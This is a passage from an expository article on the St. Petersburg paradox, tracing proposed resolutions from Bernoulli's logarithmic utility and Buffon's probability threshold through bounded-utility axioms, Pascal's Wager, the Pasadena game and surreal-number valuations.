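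The idea also explained why people buy and sell insurance. Daniel imagines Caius, a merchant who is shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to St. Petersburg at a time of year when five ships in a hundred sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, although the average loss is only 500. By Daniel's rule, Caius should still buy it if the rest of his fortune is less than 5,043 rubles, and anyone with more than 14,243 rubles can sensibly sell it to him. Both sides gain from the deal, which would be impossible if each cared only about the average number of rubles they would end up with. *Daniel Bernoulli, the Saint Petersburg Paradox, and Marginal Utility* (2024) credits Daniel with inventing marginal utility before the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons.

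The logarithm has no upper limit, so larger prizes can make the expected utility infinite again, as the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934. It also falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Daniel concluded that a man who stakes his whole fortune is a simpleton, no matter how much he might win. Taken literally, the formula also implies that a person should give up nearly everything they own to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending up with nothing. This is less absurd than it sounds, because Daniel counted the ability to earn, even by begging, as wealth, so someone with nothing at all would starve. But the formula still doesn't account for the small risks of death that people run every day for modest benefits.

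Nicolaus called the theory ingenious but thought it answered the wrong question. He wanted to know what one player justly owes another for the game, which a judge might have to decide. Two people who bet equal sums on equal terms are playing a fair game, even if one is rich and the other poor. Daniel's price depends on the buyer's fortune, so a person can use it to decide what to pay, but it doesn't settle what is fair between the two players.

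### A bank that can run out

A simpler reply, which the mathematician Alexis Fontaine gave in 1764, is that nobody could pay the larger prizes. As Pulskamp (2009) explains in *Notes to accompany the paper of Fontaine*, the winnings can't exceed the bank's wealth plus the player's stake.

Ignoring the stake, suppose that prizes double as usual up to $2ᴸ and then stop growing. Each of the first L prizes adds $1 to the expected value. The game lasts longer than L tosses with probability 1/2ᴸ, and the player then receives $2ᴸ, which adds one more dollar. The game is therefore worth L + 1 dollars, which is $31 if the bank has 2³⁰ dollars (about $1.07 billion) and $41 if the bank is about a thousand times richer.

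Buffon made a similar calculation for his own time. If the first 29 tosses were all tails, the next prize would be more than 500 million écus, which he thought might be as much as all the money in France. He therefore counted only 30 prizes, each adding half an écu to the game's expected value, and got 15 écus.

The arithmetic is the same as for Cramér's ceiling, but here the prize is capped because the bank cannot pay more, rather than because the player has no use for more. The calculation therefore works even for a player who values every dollar equally, and any game a real casino could offer has a modest expected payoff.

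Assuming that the bank has a limit doesn't give a price for the game Nicolaus described, in which the prizes never stop growing. The answer also requires the player to be certain of that limit, because any chance that the bank can pay unlimited prizes makes the expected payoff infinite.

The limit on the bank probably doesn't explain why people won't pay much, either. The philosopher Ian Hacking, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, guessed that few people would pay even $25, though the bank in this example justifies paying up to $31. Researchers have since measured what people bid. Buffon also thought 15 écus was too much, and he went on to lower the figure on other grounds.

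### Ignoring very small probabilities

Nicolaus himself had offered the first answer, in 1714. He told Montmort that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected", even if they would bring a very large gain. The idea came from his uncle Jacob Bernoulli, whose book on probability appeared in 1713 with a preface by Nicolaus. According to Neugebauer, Jacob called something morally certain if its probability was so close to 1 that nobody could perceive the difference, and morally impossible if its probability was equally close to 0. He wanted magistrates to set the threshold for moral certainty, for example at 99/100 or 999/1,000.

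In 1728, Nicolaus used this idea against Cramér's ceiling. He argued that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they are almost sure to lose, not because they would enjoy 100 million coins hardly more than 10 million. A player who pays 20 coins comes out ahead only by winning 32 or more, which has a chance of 1/32. If a sensible person treats a chance of 1/32 as zero, only the prizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 coins are left, and the game is worth 2 coins. In a letter to Daniel in 1732, Nicolaus also counted the prize of 16 coins and arrived at 2½.

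Nicolaus admitted that he could not say when a probability is small enough to ignore. If a probability of 1/99 matters, it is hard to see why 1/100 should not. Cramer objected in his reply that he could find his own ceiling by asking how much money he could use, but had no way to find the point at which a probability becomes zero. He added that he wanted a reason to justify his own refusal to play, not a guess at why other people refuse.

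Buffon looked at what people fear to try to find how small a probability must be to count as zero. His mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would live through the next day. A healthy man of that age doesn't worry about dying before tomorrow, and Buffon thought no fear was stronger than the fear of death. He concluded that people should treat any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero, whether of something they fear or something they hope for. By this rule, a single ticket in a lottery with one prize and 10,000 blanks would be worth nothing. If someone insisted on buying a ticket every day, Buffon suggested betting him at even odds that he would die before he won.

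Daniel Bernoulli liked the method but wrote to Buffon in 1762 that 1 in 100,000 would be a better figure, because the tables include people who are already ill and do fear death. Buffon accepted that a healthy man's risk was somewhat lower than the tables suggested, but not ten times lower.

With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, Cramér's game has 13 prizes that count and is worth 6½ écus. Buffon preferred a higher threshold here because he thought people care less about winning money than about staying alive. He ignored probabilities below about 1 in 1,000, which left ten prizes and a value of 5 écus, close to the average from his 2,048 games. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because he could have chosen a different threshold and the average would have risen with more games.

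Because modern prizes are twice as large as Cramér's, figures from different accounts are easy to mix up. The same answers give these prices for the two versions:

| Answer | Prizes 1, 2, 4, … | Prizes 2, 4, 8, … |
|---|---|---|
| Cramér's ceiling of 2²⁴ | 13 | 25 |
| Cramér's square root | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Daniel's logarithm, with no prior wealth | 2 | 4 |
| A bank of 2³⁰ | 16 | 31 |
| Nicolaus in 1728, ignoring 1/32 and below | 2 | 4 |
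| Buffon, ignoring 1/10,000 and below | 6½ | 13 |

The advantage of a fixed threshold over the logarithm and the square root is that it keeps the game's value finite no matter how fast the prizes grow, because only finitely many prizes are likely enough to count.

Buffon's reason for his threshold is weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even if 56-year-old men do ignore the risk of dying today, it doesn't follow that they ought to. Buffon raised the case of a man who is looking after a large sum for a friend and writes a note about it the same day, in case he dies. Buffon answered that the man does this out of consideration for his friend, not fear. But the note would be pointless if there were no chance of his dying.

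Small risks also add up. At Buffon's odds, a man who ignores the danger each morning has about a 3.5 per cent chance of dying within the year, far above the threshold. Similarly, each of the 10,001 tickets in Buffon's lottery is worth nothing by his rule, yet a person who bought them all would be certain to win. Philosophers who have revived the idea since 2013 have had to say which probabilities an agent should add together before deciding whether they are too small to matter.

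## Why the axioms seem to demand a ceiling on utility, 1934 to 1983

With Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility or Cramér's square-root utility, the St. Petersburg game is worth a modest sum only because its prizes merely double with each toss. In 1934 Karl Menger restored the paradox with larger prizes whose utility doubles with each toss.

Suppose a player's utility is the natural logarithm of their wealth, and they own W dollars. If the first heads comes on toss n, Menger's game pays W × e^(2ⁿ) − W dollars. The player then owns W × e^(2ⁿ) dollars, so their utility has risen by exactly 2ⁿ. For someone who starts with $1,000, the first five prizes are:

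| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize | Gain in utility | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $6,389 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $53,598 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | about $3 million | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | about $8.9 billion | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | about $79 quadrillion | 32 | 1 |

The last column never ends, so the expected gain in utility is infinite.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow described how to construct such a game for any utility function without an upper limit. For every n, some amount of money is worth at least 2ⁿ utils, and a St. Petersburg game that pays those amounts has infinite expected utility. For Cramér's square root, prizes of 4ⁿ dollars are enough. Utility functions that grow more slowly need bigger prizes, but only one with a ceiling keeps the expected utility finite whatever the prizes. Modern versions of the game usually leave out the money and offer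 2ⁿ units of utility directly.

### Did Menger forget the ticket price?

Economists accepted Menger's result for decades. Paul Samuelson called the paper "a modern classic that stands above all criticism", though he disliked its frequent appeals to what "normal" people would do. Peters (2011) argued in *Menger 1934 revisited* that the result rests on a mistake. Menger had written that no normal person would risk their whole fortune on the game. But the smallest prize is more than six times the player's wealth, so someone who paid $1,000 for a ticket would be certain to profit.

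Peters also points out that Menger left the ticket price out of the calculation. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a player with logarithmic utility will not pay a price that might leave them with nothing. If they have $1,000 and can borrow, they would pay any price below $7,389, but not $7,389 itself, because heads on the first toss would then leave them with nothing.

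Peters is right about the price, but the player may still value the game without limit. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, defends Menger using Samuelson's distinction between what a player would pay for a ticket and the least they would accept instead of a free one. The player with $1,000 might be offered a choice between a free ticket and a certain 10¹⁰⁰ dollars. The money would raise their utility by about 223, but the first 224 prizes alone add more than that to the ticket's expected utility. The player should therefore take the ticket, and would choose it over any certain sum, however large.

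The limit on the price also depends on the fact that owning nothing has a logarithmic utility of minus infinity. Under Cramér's square root, its utility is 0, so a player offered prizes of 4ⁿ dollars should hand over everything they own.

### Finite utilities without a ceiling

Menger appealed to what sensible people would do. Other writers have argued that a ceiling on utility follows from the axioms of expected utility theory, which would make it a requirement of rationality.

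Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms amount to three conditions. First, the agent must be able to rank all the gambles without cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Second, if it prefers one gamble to another, it must still prefer the first after mixing each, in the same proportion, with a third. Third, continuity requires that if gamble B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

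Continuity rules out infinite prizes such as heaven, but the absence of infinite prizes doesn't imply that utility is bounded. Every prize could have a finite value with no upper limit on those values, just as every whole number is finite though there is no largest one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is therefore wrong to infer that utility must be bounded because nothing can have infinite value.

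An agent who values each happy day equally has no ceiling on utility, yet obeys continuity. For this agent, a 1 in 999,999 chance of a million days, with one day otherwise, is worth exactly two days. If the prize is N days instead of a million, the chance needed to match two days is 1/(N − 1), which is always above zero. An agent who ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their expected number of happy days satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

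Their axioms mix gambles two at a time, so starting from ordinary outcomes and mixing any finite number of times produces only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, therefore covers finite gambles in one chapter and bounded utility in a later chapter on more general gambles.

### How endless gambles produce a ceiling

To derive a ceiling, one must let the agent rank gambles with infinitely many outcomes and require continuity to hold for them as well. The argument also needs a dominance rule, which says that replacing some of a gamble's prizes with better ones never makes the gamble worse. It then goes as follows:

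1. Suppose that utility has no ceiling. For each n there is then a prize worth at least 2ⁿ utils. Let G be the game that pays the nth prize with probability 1/2ⁿ.
2. Let Gₙ be a shortened game that pays the first n prizes as usual, but gives only 1 util if the coin lands tails n times in a row. It has finitely many outcomes and is worth at least n utils. By dominance, G is at least as good as Gₙ.
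3. G is therefore better than any single prize. Each prize has some finite utility, and Gₙ is worth more than that once n is large enough.
4. Now take a certain 1 util and a certain 2 utils. Continuity requires some probability p such that a p chance of playing G, with 1 util otherwise, is exactly as good as 2 utils.
5. If p is zero, the mixture is worth only 1 util. If p is positive, the mixture is at least as good as the same mixture with Gₙ in place of G, which is worth at least pn + (1 − p). That is more than 2 whenever n is greater than 1 + 1/p. No value of p works, so the supposition in step 1 was false.

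For example, if the chance of playing G is one in a million, shortening the game to 1,000,002 tosses still leaves the mixture too good. G causes the same problem for continuity as heaven, even though every prize in it is finite. The same reasoning with losses in place of prizes shows that utility must also have a floor.

The argument fails without the dominance rule, because the other axioms alone would allow an agent to value G at, say, 5 utils, whatever its payoffs.

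### Savage's seventh axiom

The statistician Leonard Savage's system of 1954 was more ambitious, because it derived an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. In Savage's theory, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and the agent has to rank all such acts, including the many with infinitely many outcomes. Savage's first six axioms lead to the expected-utility rule for acts with finitely many outcomes and allow utility to be unbounded. The seventh extends the rule to acts with infinitely many outcomes. It requires that if an agent prefers one act to every outcome that another act could produce, the agent must rank the first act at least as high as the second.

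For acts with finitely many outcomes, this already follows from the other axioms, but in general it forces a ceiling on utility. Suppose again that utility is unbounded, and let G⁺ be the same game as G but with a bigger prize for heads on the first toss. G⁺ must be better than G, because Savage's axioms require the agent to ignore the cases in which two acts have the same result. But each prize in G⁺ is finite, so the agent prefers G to every one of them. By the seventh axiom, G is then at least as good as G⁺, which is a contradiction.

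Savage did not foresee this consequence. According to Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993), Savage and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn discovered it later, and Savage acknowledged it in a footnote to the second edition of his book in 1972. Arrow found the same consequence in a similar set of axioms.

### Is the ceiling a discovery or a defect?

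Arrow took the bound as a discovery, writing that utility should be bounded because nothing else avoids the St. Petersburg paradox. Samuelson also favoured a bound, and *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* reports that he found one psychologically plausible. Some disliked the bound because it ruled out the logarithm and other convenient formulas that economists used every day. Arrow admitted in 1974 that Menger's result "clearly meets with a good deal of resistance".

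A ceiling on utility is easiest to believe in when the prizes are money, because money can buy only so much. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1977 that a lottery ticket might instead lead to an open-ended activity, such as entering a monastery, climbing a mountain or doing research that could have spectacular results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this passage to argue that payoffs could be unboundedly valuable, and adds days in heaven as an example.

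Aumann himself drew the opposite conclusion, that utility has a ceiling whatever the prizes are made of. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* summarises his argument. If utility were unbounded, then for any probability, however small, some reward would be so good that a person should trade a long and happy life for a gamble offering that probability of the reward and death otherwise. Aumann thought this unreasonable. His argument appeals to intuition about a particular choice, so it would carry weight even with someone who had never heard of Savage's axioms. A ceiling also has unwelcome consequences, which later theorems made precise.

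Other writers treat the ceiling as a sign that the axioms are too strong. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives axioms that cover some gambles with infinitely many outcomes without requiring utility to be bounded. These axioms apply only to collections of gambles that all have finite expected utility. Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, the original St. Petersburg game has finite expected utility, but Menger's version does not.

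*An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions*, published in 1986, removed the bound from a theory like Savage's by no longer requiring the agent to rank every pair of acts. Wakker took the same route and kept all of Savage's other axioms. An act is admitted if versions of it with the extreme outcomes cut off come close to it in value. An ordinary bell curve of gains and losses passes this test, because cutting it off far enough out makes the lost value as small as desired. The St. Petersburg game fails because, wherever its top payoffs are cut off, the part removed is still worth an infinite amount. Wakker knew of no sensible way to rank all gambles like the St. Petersburg game, and thought it a mistake to demand one.

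*Utility need not be bounded*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, compares these gambles to mathematical functions that have no integral. Mathematicians accept that such functions exist without concluding that numbers have an upper limit. The essay also makes the fair point that someone who accepts Savage's axioms because they lead to bounded utility can't then use the axioms as evidence that utility is bounded.

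One can also keep the endless gambles and drop continuity. This removes step 4 of the derivation, which someone who thinks G is better than any finite prize has no obvious reason to accept anyway. The standard objection is that utility has no exact meaning without continuity, because the theory relies partly on that axiom to measure it. Heinz Skala published a theory without it in 1975. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* weakens both continuity and the rule about mixtures, and in that system a long and happy life can have infinite utility. Aumann's argument then fails, because if nothing is better than such a life, no reward could tempt a person to gamble it away. But such an agent would give up any finite good for the slightest chance of a long and happy life, which is the same problem as in Pascal's Wager.

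### A game nobody could offer

Many people think the game could never take place. Fontaine and Buffon had already said that no bank could pay the larger prizes. In *The Logic of Decision*, whose second edition appeared in 1983, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers the game "is a liar", because there isn't enough money in the world. If the Treasury printed the missing notes, inflation would make them nearly worthless. Jeffrey thought the same about prizes that money can't buy, such as 2ⁿ more years of good health.

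The game theorist Lloyd Shapley had made a similar complaint in *The Petersburg Paradox* (1972), which describes the game as a possible con. No rational person would believe the promised payoff, so their refusal to pay a large fee doesn't show that it is irrational to value every dollar equally. Shapley thought it absurd to assume, as the paradox does, that the player is so gullible.

Some of the practical difficulties are less serious than they look. The bank never owes an infinite amount, so it could toss the coin first and raise the money afterwards. The coin might take too long to land heads, but Varma suggests replacing the tosses with a single random number between 0 and 1, written in binary. The first 1 comes in first place with probability ½, in second place with probability ¼, and so on, just like the coin's first heads. To avoid the problem of inflation, the Stanford Encyclopedia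 of Philosophy describes a hypothetical machine that produces pleasant experiences worth 2ⁿ utils.

None of this makes the offer believable, but it does suggest that the difficulty with the game is not purely one of bookkeeping. Shapley (1976), in *Lotteries and Menus*, agreed that unbounded utility raises a problem of its own, which arises even without a lottery. In a game Shapley called "Blank Check", a person may write any amount on a cheque. If more is always better, they have no best choice, because they could always have written a larger amount.

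### Why disbelief is not enough

In their 2012 reply, Hájek and Smithson grant that the person making the offer is almost certainly lying. But an expected-utility maximiser acts on its credence in the offer, and even a very low credence leaves the expected utility infinite. Hájek had already given an example in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, in which the agent thinks there is only one chance in a trillion that the offer is genuine. Each possible prize then adds a trillionth of a util to the expected utility instead of a whole one, but there are infinitely many prizes, so the total is still infinite.

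The arithmetic depends entirely on very remote prizes. Each prize adds a trillionth of a util to the offer's expected value, so it takes 20 trillion of them to make the offer worth 20 utils. The agent must therefore take seriously a prize that would come only after 20 trillion tosses, and must think the bank at least as likely to pay this prize as the first.

An agent could deny that. It might give a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the first heads coming on toss 100, and a far lower probability to this happening and the bank then paying up. This is reasonable, because bigger debts are harder to pay. But the agent's trust has to fall fast enough to keep the expected utility finite. If its credence that the bank would pay the nth prize is 1/n, the expected utility is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is still infinite, but if the credence is 1/n², the total is only about 1.6. Hájek thinks Jeffrey's solution is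 best understood as a joint restriction of this kind on an agent's credences and utilities. The laws of probability don't impose this restriction, so an agent can obey them and still trust the bank enough to make the expected utility infinite.

Hájek considers two simpler defences and finds that both fit badly with Jeffrey's philosophy. One is to give the offer a credence of exactly 0. That requires complete certainty about a matter of fact, and Jeffrey had argued that people's opinions need not rest on such certainty. The other is to put a ceiling on utility. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's preferences determine a single set of probabilities only if its utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor. With a ceiling, many sets of probabilities fit the same preferences, so no agent would have definite credences. This is a problem only for people who define credence as Jeffrey did.

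### What a liar can do with the game

If the contagion reply is correct, an agent with unbounded utility should worry about liars, even though Jeffrey's remark is meant to reassure us that we needn't pay them much attention. A liar only has to leave the agent with some positive credence, however low, in the full schedule of prizes, and doesn't need a bank, a coin or even a plausible story to do so.

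Hájek imagines an agent that values every dollar equally and would pay $1 million to play the St. Petersburg game. The seller then changes the terms so that the agent gets to play only if a certain lottery ticket wins, and otherwise loses its money. The expected utility is still infinite, so the agent should still pay, even if the seller lowers the ticket's chance of winning from one in a thousand to one in a trillion. The victim of an ordinary Dutch book is certain to lose, while here the seller can make a loss as close to certain as they want, but not completely certain. Hájek calls this a "1 − ε Dutch Book", where ε is the small chance that the agent gets to play.

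A ceiling on utility would stop this. If nothing could be worth more than a trillion utils to the agent and paying the fee would lower its utility by a million, it should refuse once the chance of playing falls below one in a million.

Theories that leave such games out of the ranking offer a different kind of protection. In the discussion of *Utility need not be bounded*, a commenter imagines a stranger who claims to be God and offers a pathological version of the St. Petersburg game for $1,000. The author replies that such games lie outside utility theory, and in effect gives the offer no credence. The commenter objects that some people do give such offers a little credence and have preferences about them. For those people, a theory that excludes the game does not settle whether to send the money.

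## Ranking gambles of infinite value, 1986 to 2025

Pascal's argument gives wagering for God infinite expected utility, but many other acts have it too. The philosopher Antony Duff pointed this out in 1986. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) developed the point into an argument that the Wager is invalid, meaning its conclusion doesn't follow even if all its premises are true.

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin, then wagers for God on heads and against God on tails. If p is the agent's credence in God, this plan has a p/2 chance of salvation, and p/2 × ∞ = ∞. By Pascal's arithmetic, tossing the coin is as good as wagering outright. The same is true of wagering only if a die lands on six, or only if a lottery ticket wins. Decision theorists call such plans mixed strategies.

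Someone who goes for a beer instead of thinking about God might still end up a believer, and so might someone who practises devil worship. Hájek argues that as long as the agent gives this some positive probability, both acts also have infinite expected utility. The agent then has no reason to choose any act over another.

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, replies that a person who rolls a die and misses the winning number is back where they started. If it was rational to roll once, it is rational to roll again, and someone who keeps rolling is practically certain to win eventually, so they may as well believe now. Robertson suggested avoiding this by using a bigger die after each miss. With dice of 4, 9, 16, 25 sides and so on, the chance of never rolling the winning number is ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which comes to ½.

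Monton admits that the reply works only for people who can believe at will. For someone who can only try to believe, not trying also has infinite expected utility, because belief might come anyway. Since Pascal accepted that people can't believe at will, the reply doesn't work for the readers he had in mind. Monton also describes a plan that the reply doesn't address, which is to remain an atheist for 50 years and then believe. The plan has infinite expected utility if there is any chance of living that long.

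Schlesinger's rule, which picks the option most likely to deliver the infinite prize, would rank the outright wager first. Hájek finds the rule plausible but notes that Pascal never used it. Other critics thought it arbitrary unless it followed from a general theory of how to rank gambles, and several philosophers have since tried to develop such a theory.

### Hájek's dilemma

Hájek sets two requirements for a repaired Wager. Salvation must outweigh every earthly good, however low the agent's credence in God, and a strategy that gives the agent a lower chance of wagering for God must have a lower expected utility.

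Several versions meet both requirements, including the one with a very large finite prize. In another, every outcome has an earthly score and a heavenly score, and the earthly scores matter only if the heavenly ones tie. Salvation has a heavenly score of 1 and every other outcome has 0, so wagering for God has an expected heavenly score of p and tossing the coin has p/2. Hájek also tries averaging utility over all future time. An endless heaven might average 1 unit a year, while a finite life followed by nothing averages 0, however pleasant it was.

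Hájek objects that all these versions make salvation less than the best possible reward. Pascal wrote that adding one to infinity "adds nothing to it", which suits a reward that nothing could improve. But halving ∞ also leaves it unchanged, which is why the coin toss ties with the wager. If halving the value of salvation makes it smaller, adding to it makes it larger, so a better reward is conceivable. In the version with two scores, God could have created a third kind of value that outweighed both. So either the argument is invalid or salvation is not the best possible thing.

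One might answer that people can enjoy only so much, so a greater reward would not benefit them. Hájek then asks why God would not have set that limit higher.

This is a serious problem for Pascal's theology but less so for decision theory, because an agent deciding what to do needs only a ranking of its options, whether or not the best one could be better. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio doubt that a rational person must be indifferent between salvation and salvation plus an apple. They add that the existence of a larger number doesn't show that there could be a better reward, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. They also credit Herzberg's *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (2011) with a model that has both properties Hájek thought incompatible.

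### Comparing games toss by toss

Gambles whose prizes are all finite can produce the same kind of tie. In 2008 the philosopher Mark Colyvan described the Petrograd game, which always pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game (3, 5, 9, 17 and so on instead of 2, 4, 8, 16). The Petrograd game is obviously better, but both have infinite expected utility, so an agent that looks only at expected utility is indifferent between them.

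Dominance gives the right answer here, since the Petrograd player does better however the coin lands. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "Petrogradskij" game, which is the same as Petrograd except that it pays one unit less than St. Petersburg if the first heads comes on toss 100. The chance of that is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so Petrogradskij still seems better than St. Petersburg, but dominance can't rank the two games.

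Colyvan's solution is to compare the games before adding anything up. For each possible result, take the difference between the two prizes and multiply it by the probability of that result. The sum of these products is the relative expected utility of one game over the other. For Petrograd over St. Petersburg it is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ⅛ × 1 + … = 1

For Petrogradskij, the difference on toss 100 is −1 instead of 1, so the total is 1 − 2⁻⁹⁹. Both totals are positive, so both games are better than St. Petersburg.

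The method fails when the differences are infinite. Peterson imagined two games that each offer a St. Petersburg ticket as a bonus. The player gets the ticket if the first heads comes on toss two in the Leningradskij game, or on toss three in the Leningrad game. The Leningradskij game is better because its bonus is twice as likely. But the bonus has infinite expected utility, so the sum includes ¼ × ∞ − ⅛ × ∞, which is undefined.

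Colyvan's method also needs both games to use the same coin. If the Petrograd game uses one coin and the St. Petersburg game another, the Petrograd player will sometimes win more than the St. Petersburg player and sometimes less. The probability-weighted gains and losses each add up to infinity, so the method again gives no answer, even though each game offers the same prizes with the same probabilities as before.

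### The Pasadena game

In 2004, Nover and Hájek's *Vexing expectations* described a game that has no expected utility, not even an infinite one. In their Pasadena game, someone again tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n units when n is even.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
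|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +2.67 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +6.4 | +1/5 |

Adding the last column from top to bottom gives 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, which approaches the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. But suppose that two negative terms follow each positive one:

1 − ½ − ¼ + ⅓ − ⅙ − ⅛ + ⅕ − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Combining each positive term with the negative term straight after it turns this into

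½ − ¼ + ⅙ − ⅛ + 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Each term is now half of a term in the original series, so the total is half of ln 2, or about 0.35, even though both calculations use the same terms. The positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity, and the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proved that such a series can be reordered to give any total.

Nover and Hájek challenge the natural choice of adding the terms in the order of the tosses. They imagine writing each payoff on a card, dropping the cards and picking them up in a different order. The game hasn't changed, so its value shouldn't change either. If an agent added the terms in whatever order it found the cards, whoever stacked them could make the game seem worth any price.

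Colyvan's method ranks the Altadena game above Pasadena, because Altadena pays one unit more in every case and so has a relative expected utility of 1 over Pasadena. But the method can't determine whether an agent should pay two units to play either game, because subtracting a fixed price from each payoff still leaves a series whose total depends on the order of its terms.

Kenny Easwaran's *Strong and weak expectations* (2008) proposes looking at the average payoff over many plays. If a player commits in advance to a large enough number of Pasadena games, their average payoff is almost certain to be close to ln 2, however anyone arranges the cards. Easwaran calls ln 2 the game's weak expectation. The commitment matters because a player who can stop at any time can almost certainly make as much profit as they like, whatever each game costs.

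Alexander's *Expectations and choiceworthiness* (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. *Making Do Without Expectations*, a later paper by Bartha, proves that some similar games have no weak expectation. The weak expectation also doesn't give the St. Petersburg game a finite price, since the average payoff keeps rising with the number of plays.

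### An infinity that shrinks when halved

Another approach is to replace ∞ with numbers that behave more like ordinary ones. In the 1970s the mathematician John Conway invented the surreal numbers, constructing each one to lie between a set of smaller numbers and a set of larger ones. The number ω (omega) has 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on as its set of smaller numbers, and its set of larger numbers is empty. The system also contains ω − 1, ω/2, ω² and the infinitesimal 1/ω. The usual rules of arithmetic apply, so ω/2 is less than ω, and ω − ω is 0.

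If salvation is worth ω, wagering for God is worth pω plus some finite amount, and tossing the coin is worth (p/2)ω plus some finite amount. The difference is (p/2)ω, give or take a finite amount, so the coin-tosser does infinitely worse. For an agent with a credence of 0.01 in God, leaving out the finite amounts, the options compare like this:

| Option | Chance of wagering for God | Value if salvation is ∞ | Value if salvation is ω |
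|---|---|---|---|
| Wager outright | 1 | ∞ | 0.01ω |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | ∞ | 0.005ω |
| Go for a beer | one in a million | ∞ | 0.00000001ω |

The beer still has infinite expected utility, but it no longer ties with the wager.

*Surreal Decisions* shows that the same numbers can be used to value gambles that mix infinite rewards with infinite punishments, whose expected values are undefined with ordinary infinity. An even chance of ω or −ω is worth 0, and a 90 per cent chance of ω with a 10 per cent chance of −ω is worth 0.8ω.

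Chen and Rubio also prove a surreal version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. They keep the continuity axiom by allowing infinitesimal probabilities. If $1, $2 and heaven have utilities 1, 2 and ω, then a 1/(ω − 1) chance of heaven, with $1 otherwise, is exactly as good as $2. Continuity still fails for an agent whose probabilities are all ordinary numbers. The theory covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, so it can't yet rank the Petrograd or Pasadena games.

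In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha (2007) gets the same ranking of wagers without new numbers. Bartha measures outcomes against each other, starting from some bad outcome Z, instead of giving each outcome a utility. Salvation is infinitely better than a good meal if the agent would give up the meal for any chance of salvation, however small, even if the alternative is Z. Measured against salvation, every earthly outcome scores 0 and salvation scores 1. Wagering for God therefore scores p, and tossing the coin scores p/2.

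Bartha gives up only one standard axiom, continuity. A drawback is that a wonderful earthly life and a miserable one both score 0 on this scale, so the agent has to measure them against something else to tell them apart.

According to Bartha, to say that salvation is infinitely valuable to someone is just to say that they would already trade any earthly good for a chance of it. His theory shows that such a person can have orderly preferences, but it gives nobody else a reason to share them.

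With surreal numbers, a rival prophet can also promise a larger infinity. If one god offers ω and another offers ω², a one-in-a-trillion chance of ω² is better than a guaranteed ω. Chen and Rubio describe an agent with a credence of 0.5 in Zeus, who rewards his own followers, and 0.1 in Apollo, who rewards atheists. Apollo's reward is a higher order of infinity, so the agent should be an atheist.

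Bartha suggests a principle that would prevent this sort of bidding. An agent that compares two infinitely good rewards from the standpoint of an earthly life could treat them as equally good, just as two stars can look equally far from earth even if one is much more distant. The agent would then choose the more probable god. But Bartha offers this only as prudent advice, and accepts that someone could reasonably prefer to gamble on the larger reward.

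### Adding up endless prizes

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, instead uses the hyperreal numbers to value gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Ord represents an endless sum by the sequence of its running totals. For 1 + 1 + 1 + … the totals are 1, 2, 3, …, which represent a number Ord calls ω. For 2 + 2 + 2 + … they are 2, 4, 6, …, which represent 2ω. One sequence represents a larger number than another if its terms are larger from some point on.

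Ord values the St. Petersburg game by going through the payoffs 1, 2, 3, 4, … in order of size and adding each one multiplied by its probability. Only the payoffs 2, 4, 8 and so on can occur, and each adds 1. The running totals are therefore 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, and the game is worth log₂ ω, rounded down, which is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a heaven worth ω is therefore better than a St. Petersburg ticket, and a 50% chance of a ticket is worth half as much as the ticket. But adding up the same game toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, or ω, so the game's value depends on the method of adding.

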